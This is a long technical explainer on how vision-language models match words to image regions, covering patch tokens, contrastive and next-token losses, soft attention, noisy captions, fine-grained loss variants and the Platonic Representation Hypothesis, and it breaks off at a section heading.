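# How vision-language models match words to image regions: why the match is implicit and noisy, and whether aligning in stages helps

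## How a vision-language model connects text to parts of an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some take an image and a caption and score how well they match. Others take an image and a question, such as "What colour is the cup?", and write an answer. Chat assistants that accept images and software agents that find and click buttons on a screen use question-answering models.

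To answer a question about the colour of a cup that sits beside a plate, a vision-language model has to connect the word "cup" with the part of the image that shows the cup and take the colour from there. This correspondence between pieces of text and the parts of an image they describe is called alignment. (AI researchers also use the word for making systems act on human values, which is a separate subject.) Most training examples have no labels that tie words to regions, so models learn the match as a by-product of another task, as a set of weights over the whole image.

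### From pixels to visual tokens

Most current vision-language models first cut an image into small squares, called patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network built for text could process an image this way. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, with P = 14, a 336 × 336 pixel photograph of a red cup on a table, next to a blue plate, becomes a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches.

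Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A learned matrix converts them into a vector of fixed length, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The 576 vectors then pass through the vision encoder, a stack of transformer layers like those in language models. In a transformer, each position in a sequence can take in information from other positions. After the encoder, the cup patch's vector can therefore also hold information about the plate and the table.

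The encoder's vectors differ in length and kind from those the language model takes as input, so a small network called the connector converts them. The connector outputs visual tokens, which are vectors in the same format as the language model's word vectors. The language model places them in one sequence with the words of the question. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model built from an existing vision encoder and an existing language model, with a single learned matrix as the connector. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), the InternVL and Qwen-VL series later adopted this layout of encoder, connector and language model.

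A visual token can represent several patches. The connector in Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL models compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The patches are 16 pixels wide, so each token covers 32 × 32 pixels, and *VTCBench* (2025) reports 784 tokens for an 896 × 896 image. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 averages the 4,096 patches of an image that size into 256 tokens. Each of these covers 56 × 56 pixels, so a cup 40 pixels wide shares every token it touches with something else, and no later step can match a word to the cup alone by selecting tokens.

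### Two designs and how developers train them

The caption-scoring models have two separate encoders, one for images and one for text. The best-known is CLIP, from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each encoder reduces its input to one vector. For a batch of N pairs (they used 32,768), the training procedure computes the similarity of all N × N combinations, then pushes the N true pairs up and the N² − N false ones down. For image i the loss is

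$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and $\tau$ is a learned number, the temperature, that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. A mirror-image term makes each caption pick out its own image, and the total averages the two.

Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to predicting "only which text as a whole is paired with which image". In their comparison on image recognition, the new method learned four times as efficiently as a baseline that predicted the caption's words without their order. Its loss has no term for any single patch or word.

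Models that write answers use a connector to join a vision encoder to a language model, which reads the visual tokens and generates text. In training, the model uses the image, the question and the answer so far to assign a probability to each possible next word, and the loss is lower the more probability it gives to the correct one. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector on about 595,000 captioned images. Then they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 sample conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises. GPT-4 had generated those samples from captions and lists of object boxes, all given as text, without the images. LLaVA received each sample with its photograph, but no links between phrases and boxes.

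The two designs overlap in practice, since models that write answers usually reuse the vision encoder from a model that scores captions. LLaVA uses CLIP's encoder, and Qwen3-VL started from a similar one, SigLIP 2. CLIP's loss applies to one vector per image, but LLaVA uses the grid of patch vectors from which that vector is computed, and the loss shaped those only indirectly.

Some newer models, such as Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling, have no pretrained vision encoder and pass lightly processed image patches straight into the language model (*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, 2026). In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without an encoder from scratch, using the same total computation for each. An encoder trained together with the language model did as well as one trained beforehand. A model with no encoder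 did worse on questions about images, especially charts and printed text, even when they added 0.4 billion parameters to match the encoder's size. They trained all the models with a loss on text tokens only. So however the image enters the model, attention has to match patches to words.

### Attention and the meaning of "soft"

Attention is the operation by which one position in the sequence takes in information from others. In the formula of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, it reads

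$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

It is easier to follow for one word. From the current vector for "cup", the model computes a query $q$ by multiplying with a learned matrix. From each visual token i it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, with two further learned matrices. The score of token i is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each of them:

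$$s_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

The middle expression, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values, and it goes into the vector for "cup". In the matrix version, the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $K^{\top}$ is K with rows and columns swapped, so $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and very large scores make the gradient of the softmax almost zero, which slows learning.

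Now suppose the image had only four patches, with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the word "cup".

| Patch shows | Score $s_i$ | $e^{s_i}$ | Weight $\alpha_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| plate | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| table | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| wall | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The cup patch gets the largest weight, 53 per cent, so the vector for "cup" receives a blend that is about half cup, a fifth each of plate and table, and a little wall. This match is called soft because all four patches contribute, as the softmax never outputs exactly zero. A hard match would use only the cup patch.

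How much attention goes to the other patches depends on the gaps between scores and the number of patches. Doubling all four scores raises the cup patch's weight to 0.78. In the full grid of 576 patches, a patch with a score of 2 gets a weight of only 0.013 if all the others score 0. A real model needs much larger gaps to concentrate its attention.

Real models also compute many sets of attention weights at once, because each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, and Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer. In a language model, the softmax makes the weights on earlier words and visual tokens sum to one, so more weight on text leaves less for the image. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, also get a lot of weight while carrying little relevant information. An attention map, which shows one word's weights over the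 image, therefore represents one head or some average of heads, and no single map is the definitive match between "cup" and the photograph.

Soft alignment predates vision-language models and comes from machine translation, where early neural systems encoded a whole source sentence as one vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) had their system compute a set of weights over all the source words for each word it produced, and trained those weights together with the translation. They give the example of "the man", which becomes "l'homme" in French. A hard alignment would tie "l'" to "the" alone, but the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the next word, so it helps to spread the weight over both words. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, applied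 the idea to image captioning, with weights over image locations instead of source words and no object detector. They also built a hard version that samples one location per word. It needed a more elaborate training method, whereas the soft version is smooth and could be trained with ordinary backpropagation. The weights may not be a true alignment, however. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared translation weights with the output of a conventional word-alignment tool and found that the two could disagree.

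### Following the question through the layers

Researchers have also traced how trained models use this mechanism to answer questions, mostly by cutting connections. In the LLaVA models, the image comes first in the sequence and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so words can take information from visual tokens but not the reverse. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked chosen links in four such models by setting the scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights exactly zero, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In the lower layers, general information about the whole image moves into the question's words. In the middle layers, those words receive information about the objects the question concerns. In the higher layers, the result moves from the question's words to the last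 position, where the model produces its answer. In the cup example, the colour reaches the answer largely through the question's words.

An experiment in *What's in the Image?* (2024) points the same way. When generated words could not draw on the image directly, the model still described part of the scene, with an F1 score (a combined measure of correct and missed items) of 0.4. When the prompt's words were cut off from the image instead, the description failed completely.

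Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, changed the visual tokens and left the links intact. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, fed the edited version in at some points of the network and the original at others, and asked what colour the object was. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, editing the tokens at the language model's input changed 65 to 74 per cent of the answers, while editing only the extra image features that these models add in later layers changed none. In DeepStack, the earlier model from which Qwen3-VL borrowed the idea of adding features in later layers, editing the input changed 5 per cent of the answers and editing the later-layer features changed 63 per cent. Answers therefore depend on what the visual tokens contain, but the decisive information enters at different places in models of similar design. Neither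 this test nor the blocking experiments establish that the attention weight from a given word fell on the right patch. Zhang and colleagues also analysed only questions that the models had answered correctly.

### Three things called alignment

Papers in this field use "alignment" for at least three relations, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

One kind of match is between a whole image and a whole caption, which CLIP's loss trains. A model can match the cup photograph to its caption by detecting a cup, a plate and something red, without identifying whether the cup or the plate is red.

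"Alignment" can also mean the match between a word or phrase and a region. This is the sense that matters for the colour of the cup, and the one used from here on. In *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) describe it as a search task in which the phrase is the query and the model has to find the patches that fit it.

In the remaining sense of "alignment", the vectors for an image and its description lie near each other inside the model. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this representational alignment, and uses "behavioural alignment" to mean that the model's answers are accurate. Developers use the representational sense when they talk about an "alignment stage". LLaVA's first stage is called "feature alignment" and Qwen3-VL's is called "vision-language alignment",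 and both train only the connector. This makes visual tokens readable to the language model, but it does not specify that "cup" belongs to one patch and "plate" to another.

*Multimodal Machine Learning* (Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency, 2017), a survey of systems that combine text, images and sound, draws another distinction that applies to matching words to image regions. Alignment is explicit when the main objective is to find the correspondence, as when a system matches the steps of a recipe to a cooking video. It is implicit when the correspondence is an intermediate, often hidden, step towards another goal, and the survey's leading example is attention. The survey counts some methods as explicit even though they learn without labelled correspondences, because the distinction depends on the objective.

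By this definition, a LLaVA model that answers the question about the cup aligns implicitly, because its training rewarded the word "red" regardless of how the model arrived at it. Qwen3-VL's training combines implicit and explicit alignment. After the connector stage, its developers trained the whole model on about a trillion tokens, mostly ordinary text, captions, documents and questions. The data also included some grounding tasks, in which the model has to locate the thing that a phrase describes. These tasks train the match directly, while the rest of the data trains it only as a by-product.

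## Why training does not say which word goes with which region

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss. Neither of the two common losses has a term for matching a word like "cup" to the image patches that show the cup, so training does not directly correct a wrong match.

### What the two losses contain

Written with an explicit label for every combination of image i and caption j in a batch of N pairs, CLIP's loss is

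$$L_{\text{pair}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_{ij}\left(\log p_{ij}+\log q_{ij}\right)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of caption j for image i, which generalizes the fraction in the earlier formula, and $q_{ij}$ is the probability of image j for caption i. The label $y_{ij}$ is 1 if i and j came from the same pair and 0 otherwise. It is the only label in the formula, and it applies to whole images and whole captions.

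The single image vector therefore needs only enough detail to pick out the right caption in the batch. Bica, Ilić and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* that training can discard other details. If no other caption in the batch contains the word "cup", evidence of a cup anywhere in the photograph is enough to match the caption.

A model that writes answers has a different loss. For an image I and a text of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_l$ (words or parts of words), it is

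$$L_{\text{next}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{l} c_j \log p(t_j \mid I, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}),\qquad c_j=1$$

The label is the next token, and every token has the same weight $c_j$ in the loss. The attention weights affect the loss only through the probability p. Two sets of attention weights that give the same probability have the same loss, even if one falls on the cup and the other on the plate. After "she drank her coffee from a red", the text alone makes "cup" likely, so little error remains for training to use in correcting the match between word and region.

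*Align2Ground*, a 2019 method for locating phrases in images, had to learn which phrase belongs to which region using only labels that paired captions with images. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2023) formalize the problem in *CoDet*. A concept word in a caption implies that at least one region shows the object, but which region it is "remains unknown".

### A dog, some grass and three models

A small example shows that the gap can be impossible to close from the data. Suppose that every training photograph shows a dog on grass. The photographs differ in other things, such as a ball or a fence. A model compares every word w of a caption T with every region r of an image I, keeps the best match for each word and adds them up:

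$$S(I,T)=\sum_{w\in T}\ \max_{r\in I}\ m(w,r)$$

According to *Flickr30k Entities* (2015), some image–sentence systems of the mid-2010s used this kind of average and treated the matches as hidden quantities. Using an average would not change the argument.

Let a match m be either 1 or 0, and compare three models that differ only in how they treat "dog" and "grass".

| Model | "dog" matches | "grass" matches | "dog, grass" on a training photo | "dog" on a photo of a dog on a sofa | "grass" on the sofa photo |
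|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | dog region | grass region | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped | grass region | dog region | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blurred | both | both | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |

Every training photograph contains both regions, so each of the two words has a match of 1 in every photograph under all three models. The models treat all other words alike. Each image-caption pair, matched or mismatched, therefore gets the same score from all three models, and the models' losses are equal. Training does not favour the correct model, and adding more photographs of dogs on grass would not change that.

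Only a photograph that shows a dog without grass, or grass without a dog, can distinguish the models. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the correct model gives the caption "dog" a score of 1 and the swapped model gives it 0. The blurred model also gives "dog" a score of 1, so only its score for the false caption "grass" distinguishes it from the correct model.

Real collections contain dogs on sofas as well as on grass, so the match for "dog" is fairly clear. It is less clear for things that nearly always appear together, such as a train and its rails. CoDet, a method from Ma and colleagues, relies on variation in what appears together. It collects images whose captions share a word, looks for the object that recurs in all of them and ties the word to that object. Ma and colleagues note that several concepts may recur in the same group, as grass does with dogs, so they also use the word's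 text vector to help choose between them. On a detection benchmark with 1,203 categories, their largest model scored 37.0 on rare categories, 4.2 points above the previous best result, so variation in the data can do much to show which word goes with which object.

The closest controlled test of whether scale can make up for a lack of variation is about attributes. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, trained small CLIP models on artificial images of handwritten digits with six attributes, such as colour, size and rotation. Each test image showed two digits, and the model had to choose between the correct caption and one that swapped an attribute between the digits, so guessing would score 50 per cent. To make the training data realistic, they counted how many objects and attributes were described in the captions of 100 real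 web images and copied those proportions.

With these data, the models scored between 50 and 55 per cent on every attribute. Increasing the batch size sixteenfold and the vector size eightfold raised the score for rotation to 74 per cent and for size to 65, but the other four attributes stayed at 55 or below. The researchers then changed the data so that every image showed two equally prominent digits and every caption described both, with an average of 3.5 attributes per digit. The small model reached 90 to 95 per cent on four attributes and 62 and 66 on the others, and the large one reached at least 98 on all six.

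Accuracy fell again when descriptions had more than about 3.5 attributes per digit, probably because an unordered list of that many words is enough to tell the images in a batch apart. The data were synthetic, and Gurung and colleagues enlarged the batch and the model but not the number of images. Still, the result agrees with the example: a model learns a correspondence when it cannot reach a low loss on the data without it. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* likewise found, in controlled models trained from scratch, that the skill carries over to new combinations once the data cover enough of them.

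### Captions as noisy labels

Unlike the dog-and-grass captions, real captions are often both inaccurate and incomplete, and each defect weakens the link between word and region in a different way.

People describe what stands out. Gurung and colleagues found at least one salient object in more than 90 of their 100 web images. When they added a salient digit to their artificial images at that rate, always in the centre and named first in the caption, the models learned almost nothing about which attribute belonged to which digit. *CLIP Under the Microscope* reports similar biases in CLIP, whose text encoder favours the first object in a caption and whose image encoder favours larger objects. It traces both biases to the training process and to LAION, an open collection of web pairs.

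Longer captions do not remove the problem by themselves. Machine-written captions in one widely used collection open with a summary sentence, and *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) tested how Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to long captions, handles it. The average similarity between an image and its own caption was 0.320 with the summary alone and 0.308 with the full text, so adding true details lowered the score slightly. The paper proposes also training on a copy of each caption without its first sentence, so that matching the summary is no longer enough.

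Web text often does not describe the image at all. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists mismatched captions, boilerplate and spam among the defects of scraped pairs. *Squeeze Out Tokens from Sample for Finer-Grained Data Governance* (2025) gives the example of a photo of a stupa, a Buddhist monument, whose caption is about a "team". People post pictures to share an experience, so they write about what the picture does not show.

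Developers filter such data, but the usual rules drop very short texts, tiny images, duplicates and text in the wrong language without checking whether the text fits the picture. Another common filter, CLIP's own similarity score, does check this and removes the worst mismatches. However, it scores the pair as a whole, so, like the loss, it doesn't check which word goes with which region. Ma and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which good region–word pairs require a model that already matches regions to words, and training that model requires good pairs.

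The label $y_{ij}=0$ can be wrong too. MSCOCO, a standard set of photographs with five captions each, labels a photograph's own captions as matches and all others as mismatches. When annotators and matching models rechecked the dataset, the number of fitting captions per image rose from 5 to 17.9, and fitting images per caption from 1 to 8.5, according to *Ambiguity-Aware and High-Order Relation Learning for Multi-Grained Image-Text Matching* (2025). If a training batch includes two photographs of dogs on grass, training therefore pushes the caption "a dog on grass" away from one of them.

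Many words in the training text match no region of the image. *Seeing the Image* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tokens used to train answer-writing models into those that depend on the image, such as "red truck", those that do not, such as "context" or "provides", and those that contradict it. Three annotators checked 100 samples from each of two popular sets of machine-written descriptions for false statements about the image, and about half the samples had one. GPT-4 wrote one of the two sets, LLaVA's, without access to the photographs. When a description mentions "a black car" but the image shows a street without one, the model learns to produce those words from something other than the car.

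Finally, even a perfect caption does not pair one word with one region. "Dog" covers dozens of patches, "children" may cover three separate areas, and "large", "brown" and "dog" all belong to the same one. A method from late 2025 treats this as uncertainty about regions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross Modal Fine-Grained Alignment via Granularity-Aware and Region-Uncertain Modeling*, give the model K learned vectors, each of which gathers patches into one candidate region. A patch can belong to several regions, because its weights come from a separate yes-or-no function for each region and do not compete in a softmax. The model then represents region k by a bell curve instead of a point:

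$$z_{lk}=\mu_k+\epsilon_{lk}\,\sigma_k,\qquad \epsilon_{lk}\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The mean $\mu_k$ is the weighted average of the patches in the region, and a small network predicts the spread $\sigma_k$ from that mean. For every patch $l$, the model draws a sample $z_{lk}$. It then averages the samples into one region vector and compares that vector with the words. An ambiguous region can have a wide spread and so lie near several words at once.

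On Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, the complete method scored 516.2 out of a possible 600 on a sum of six retrieval measures, and 508.3 without the uncertainty part. Giving the uncertain regions too much weight made results worse. These scores measure whether the model finds the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The evidence that it matches words to the correct regions is a few heat maps. Retrieval can be strong even when that matching is poor. *β-CLIP* (2025) cites work in which a simple projection of all patches into the text space kept retrieval strong while the spatial pattern among the patches collapsed.

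*PowerCLIP* (Kawamura, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) matches sets of regions to phrases. M regions have $2^M$ possible sets, so it uses an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to M.

### Losses that sharpen the match without region labels

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers changed nearly every term of the two losses in search of a better match, mostly without new annotation. The earliest of these methods, FILIP, left the pair-matching loss alone and replaced the score inside it. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *FILIP*, let each word vector $t_k$ find its most similar patch vector $v_r$ and averaged over the $n$ words:

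$$s_{ij}=v_i\cdot t_j\quad\longrightarrow\quad s^{T}_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{r}\ t_k\cdot v_r$$

A second score, for the image-to-caption direction, matches each patch to its most similar word. FILIP excludes the empty padding tokens that fill up short captions. Including them hurt performance, probably because patches were matched to them instead of to real words. In the paper's own test, the larger FILIP model recognised 77.1 per cent of images on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, compared with 75.3 per cent for CLIP.

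FILIP uses the score from the dog-and-grass example, averaged. Every patch contributes directly to the loss, but the swapped model still scores as well as the correct one.

SPARC keeps CLIP's loss and adds a second one. For each word l, it computes the similarity $s_{lp}$ to every patch p, rescales these so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, sets everything below a threshold of 1/P to zero (P is the number of patches) and divides by the sum. The resulting weights $a_{lp}$ give the word its own average of patches, $c_l=\sum_p a_{lp}v_p$. The added loss then asks the model to pick out the word from the other words of the same caption:

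$$L_{\text{SPARC}}=\lambda_g L_{\text{pair}}+\lambda_f L_f,\qquad L_f\ \text{averages}\ -\log\frac{\exp(\phi(c_l,t_l)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\phi(c_l,t_k)/\tau)}$$

with a mirror-image term, where $\phi$ is cosine similarity. Take the four patches from the earlier table, with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 for "cup". The rescaled scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and exactly 0, where softmax gave the wall 0.07. In a real model the cut is milder than it looks. With 196 patches the threshold is about 0.005, so it removes only patches very close to the bottom of the range.

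Bica and colleagues chose these weights because softmax tends to favour one patch per word, even when every patch showing the dog should count. Putting softmax back lowered the ImageNet score by 2 points (72.6 to 70.6), and removing the threshold lowered it by half a point.

The added loss rules out the blurred model in the example. If "dog" and "grass" match both regions equally, they get the same average of patches, and the model cannot match that average to one word over the other. The loss does not penalize the swapped model, because its "dog" average comes entirely from grass patches but still matches its "dog" vector better than its "grass" vector.

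Bica and colleagues also trained the earlier methods from scratch on the same data with the same architecture. In one test, each model received the names of the objects in a photograph and labeled each patch with the closest name. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, where 100 is perfect.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Overlap, Pascal VOC | Overlap, Pascal Context |
|---|---|---|---|
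| CLIP | 71.6 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| FILIP | 56.6 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| SPARC | 72.6 | 27.4 | 21.7 |

Three other word-to-patch losses also scored below plain CLIP on both overlap tests. FILIP was unstable in training, as Yao and colleagues had warned, and the comparison left out some of their extra techniques, so it may understate FILIP's performance. Still, training with a loss that compares words with patches does not guarantee that a model will locate objects better.

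SoftCLIP changes the label instead of the score. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SoftCLIP*, replaced the strict 1 and 0 with

$$\tilde y_{ij}=(1-\beta)\,y_{ij}+\beta\, r_{ij},\qquad \beta=0.3$$

where $r_{ij}$ measures how similar the objects in images i and j are. The caption "a dog on grass" then keeps some credit for another dog photograph. In the other direction, the similarity comes from the names of the detected objects. Trained on about 3 million and 12 million web pairs, the model gained 6.8 and 7.2 points on ImageNet over CLIP, reaching 24.2 and 43.2 per cent. The method repairs false negatives between whole pairs and has no term for a word and its region. It also depends on an object detector, which had itself learned from labelled objects.

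For models that write answers, the term to change is the weight $c_j$. The method of Xiao and colleagues, CAL, runs the model once with the image and once without, and records for each token how much the image raises its score before the softmax. The difference, $\Delta_j$, is large for "red truck" and small for "context" or for a black car that is not there. The new weight is

$$c_j=1\quad\longrightarrow\quad c_j=\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_j=\text{average of }\Delta\text{, limited to between 1 and 5, over a window of 3 tokens}$$

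With CAL, tokens that depend on the image count up to five times as much as the others. On a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, this raised accuracy on questions about charts from 63.8 to 67.2. When Xiao and colleagues swapped images among 10 to 30 per cent of the training samples, performance fell markedly more with ordinary training than with CAL. On a test of locating the object a phrase describes, CAL gained only 0.6 to 0.7 points. A small gain fits the formula, since $\Delta_j$ reflects whether the image mattered for a word but not which part of the image did.

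None of these methods solved the problem. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that recent leading encoders still struggle to match patches to text, and that the largest models are often worse at it than smaller ones. On a patch-labelling test, the team's own earlier large model scored 11.4, while a smaller model trained to reproduce its outputs scored 33.5. The larger model did better on the other tasks the team had reported.

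Cao and colleagues traced the gap to a part of the loss that involves no text. During training, a student network receives an image with most patches hidden and must reproduce the vectors that a teacher network computes from the full image:

$$L=-\sum_{i} m_i\; h_t(I)_i\cdot\log h_s(I_{\text{mask}})_i$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_s$ are the teacher's and student's outputs for patch i, and $m_i$ is 1 for hidden patches and 0 for visible ones. This term does not require the vectors of visible patches to match what those patches show. The smaller model had trained with no patches hidden and a loss on all of them. In a test with student and teacher of equal size, the overlap score rose from 16.0 with three quarters of the patches hidden to 31.4 with none hidden. The new loss still hides patches but drops $m_i$, so that every patch counts. With this loss, the large model's score rose from 29.1 to 37.2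 on Pascal VOC and from 3.5 to 17.6 on a harder test with 150 categories.

This suggests that poor matches have a cause besides missing labels: a model cannot reliably match a word to a patch if the patch's vector no longer represents what the patch shows. Keeping the vectors local does not require region labels, but it does not resolve the dog-and-grass ambiguity either, because a vector that accurately represents the dog can still be matched to the wrong word.

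### Evidence that a match forms anyway

Models do learn useful matches from captions alone. *Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Phrase Grounding* (2020) shows word-to-region attention that distinguishes a bride and groom from other men and women in the same picture, and picks out parts of objects, such as a toddler's shirt. Those are selected examples, and a detector had already outlined the regions to choose from. Such methods were well behind those trained with region labels. Flickr30k Entities reports much better localization for a model trained on true region–phrase pairs than for the same model without them. *Distributed Attention for Grounded Image Captioning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same gap for caption-writing models, whose attention often covered only part of the object.

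More recent evidence suggests that attention picks out the right patches very early in training. Nguyen, Tran and Ngo (2026), in *ITSELF*, studied person search, where a system must find one pedestrian among many photographs from a description of clothes and belongings. During training, they kept only the patches with the highest attention weights in the image encoder's last layer and masked the rest. By the third pass through the data, masking lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, however many patches they kept. The remaining patches lay on body parts, clothes and carried objects. The training method they built on these patches beat the best earlier CLIP-based results by 1 to 2 points on three benchmarks.

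The finding is evidence that attention can separate relevant patches from background without region labels. But the encoder came from CLIP, so it had already been trained at length on web image-text pairs before the "earliest epochs", and photographs of single pedestrians contain few objects to confuse with one another. The test also used the image encoder's attention, which involves no words and identifies the patches that matter for the picture as a whole. In the dog-and-grass case, both the dog and the grass could be among those patches regardless of which word the model matched to each, and masking everything else would not make the swapped model perform any worse.

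## What images and captions do not share

Better losses and more varied data can teach a model which word goes with which region, but only if its image and text representations are compatible. The two usually come from separately trained networks. A caption such as "a red cup next to a blue plate" leaves out the cup's handle, its exact shade and the light in the room. If image vectors and text vectors are arranged differently, a connector cannot translate between them by a general rule and has to learn the match for each word from examples of that word.

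### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The case for compatibility comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on one shared statistical model of the world. Images and sentences depict the same reality, so networks that model either well enough should come to agree on which things are similar.

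"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that networks trained on images and networks trained on text should converge on similar representations, because few solutions work for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also proves a version of this claim for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one image and one description. In that world, a network that learns to distinguish events that occur together from events that don't will learn the same similarities from images as from text.

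To test the idea on real models, Huh and colleagues needed to compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions and no common axes. They took n images with captions. For item i, let $N^{\text{img}}_k(i)$ be its k nearest neighbours according to an image model and $N^{\text{text}}_k(i)$ its k nearest neighbours according to a language model that reads only the captions. The score is the average overlap:

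$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^{\text{img}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means identical neighbours, and unrelated models score about k/n, which is about 0.01 with 1,024 Wikipedia images and k = 10. More capable language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest score was 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or major differences between the models.

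They also concede that two models cannot converge if they have access to different information. No description conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". In such cases they expect agreement only up to a cap, set by the information that image and text share, which "might or might not be practically important". They infer that a language model should have some grounding in images before it has seen any image-text pairs, and that the pairs may mainly reduce the number of examples the model needs.

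### How fine the agreement is

Later work has mostly confirmed that image and text models agree on broad categories and cast doubt on anything finer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a set of 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour is often not very similar to it. For a photograph of a car, both models may pick the only other car. In a larger set, the image model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the set to 15 million items and kept k, the number of neighbours compared, at 10, the score for one pair of image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models, or of language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When they instead increased k with the set to cover the nearest 1 per cent of items, the score for image and text held steady.

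They also tested whether short captions limited the agreement between image and language models, using machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two models of the same kind.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different flaw in the evidence. Many similarity measures rise when models get wider or deeper, even if the models have nothing in common. They shuffled the image–caption pairs to measure the score expected by chance, then corrected for it. For linear CKA, which compares whole spaces, the correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85, so they conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues answer that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the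 nearest 1 per cent, which is already a coarse grouping and would make the two results consistent.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared every layer of an image model with every layer of a language model to find where the agreement arises. The overlap appeared mainly in later layers, but the final layers never gave the best match. The overlap peaked at 0.143, between layer 21 of the image model DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. About 100 dimensions preserved most of it, although the language models' vectors have between 1,536 and 5,120. A connector like LLaVA's feeds visual tokens into the language model's input, well before the layers where the overlap appears.

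Koepke and colleagues reported that the link between language models' ability and their agreement with image models levels off for recent models. Herbst and colleagues found that the link depends on the captions. With long, careful human descriptions, language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.66 with their agreement with the image model DINOv3. The correlation was still 0.59 when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, but only 0.26 on a set of short synthetic captions. With good captions, the overlap between separately trained image and text models passed 0.3 and exceeded the overlap between CLIP's two encoders. Pairs of models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

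### When a linear map can exist

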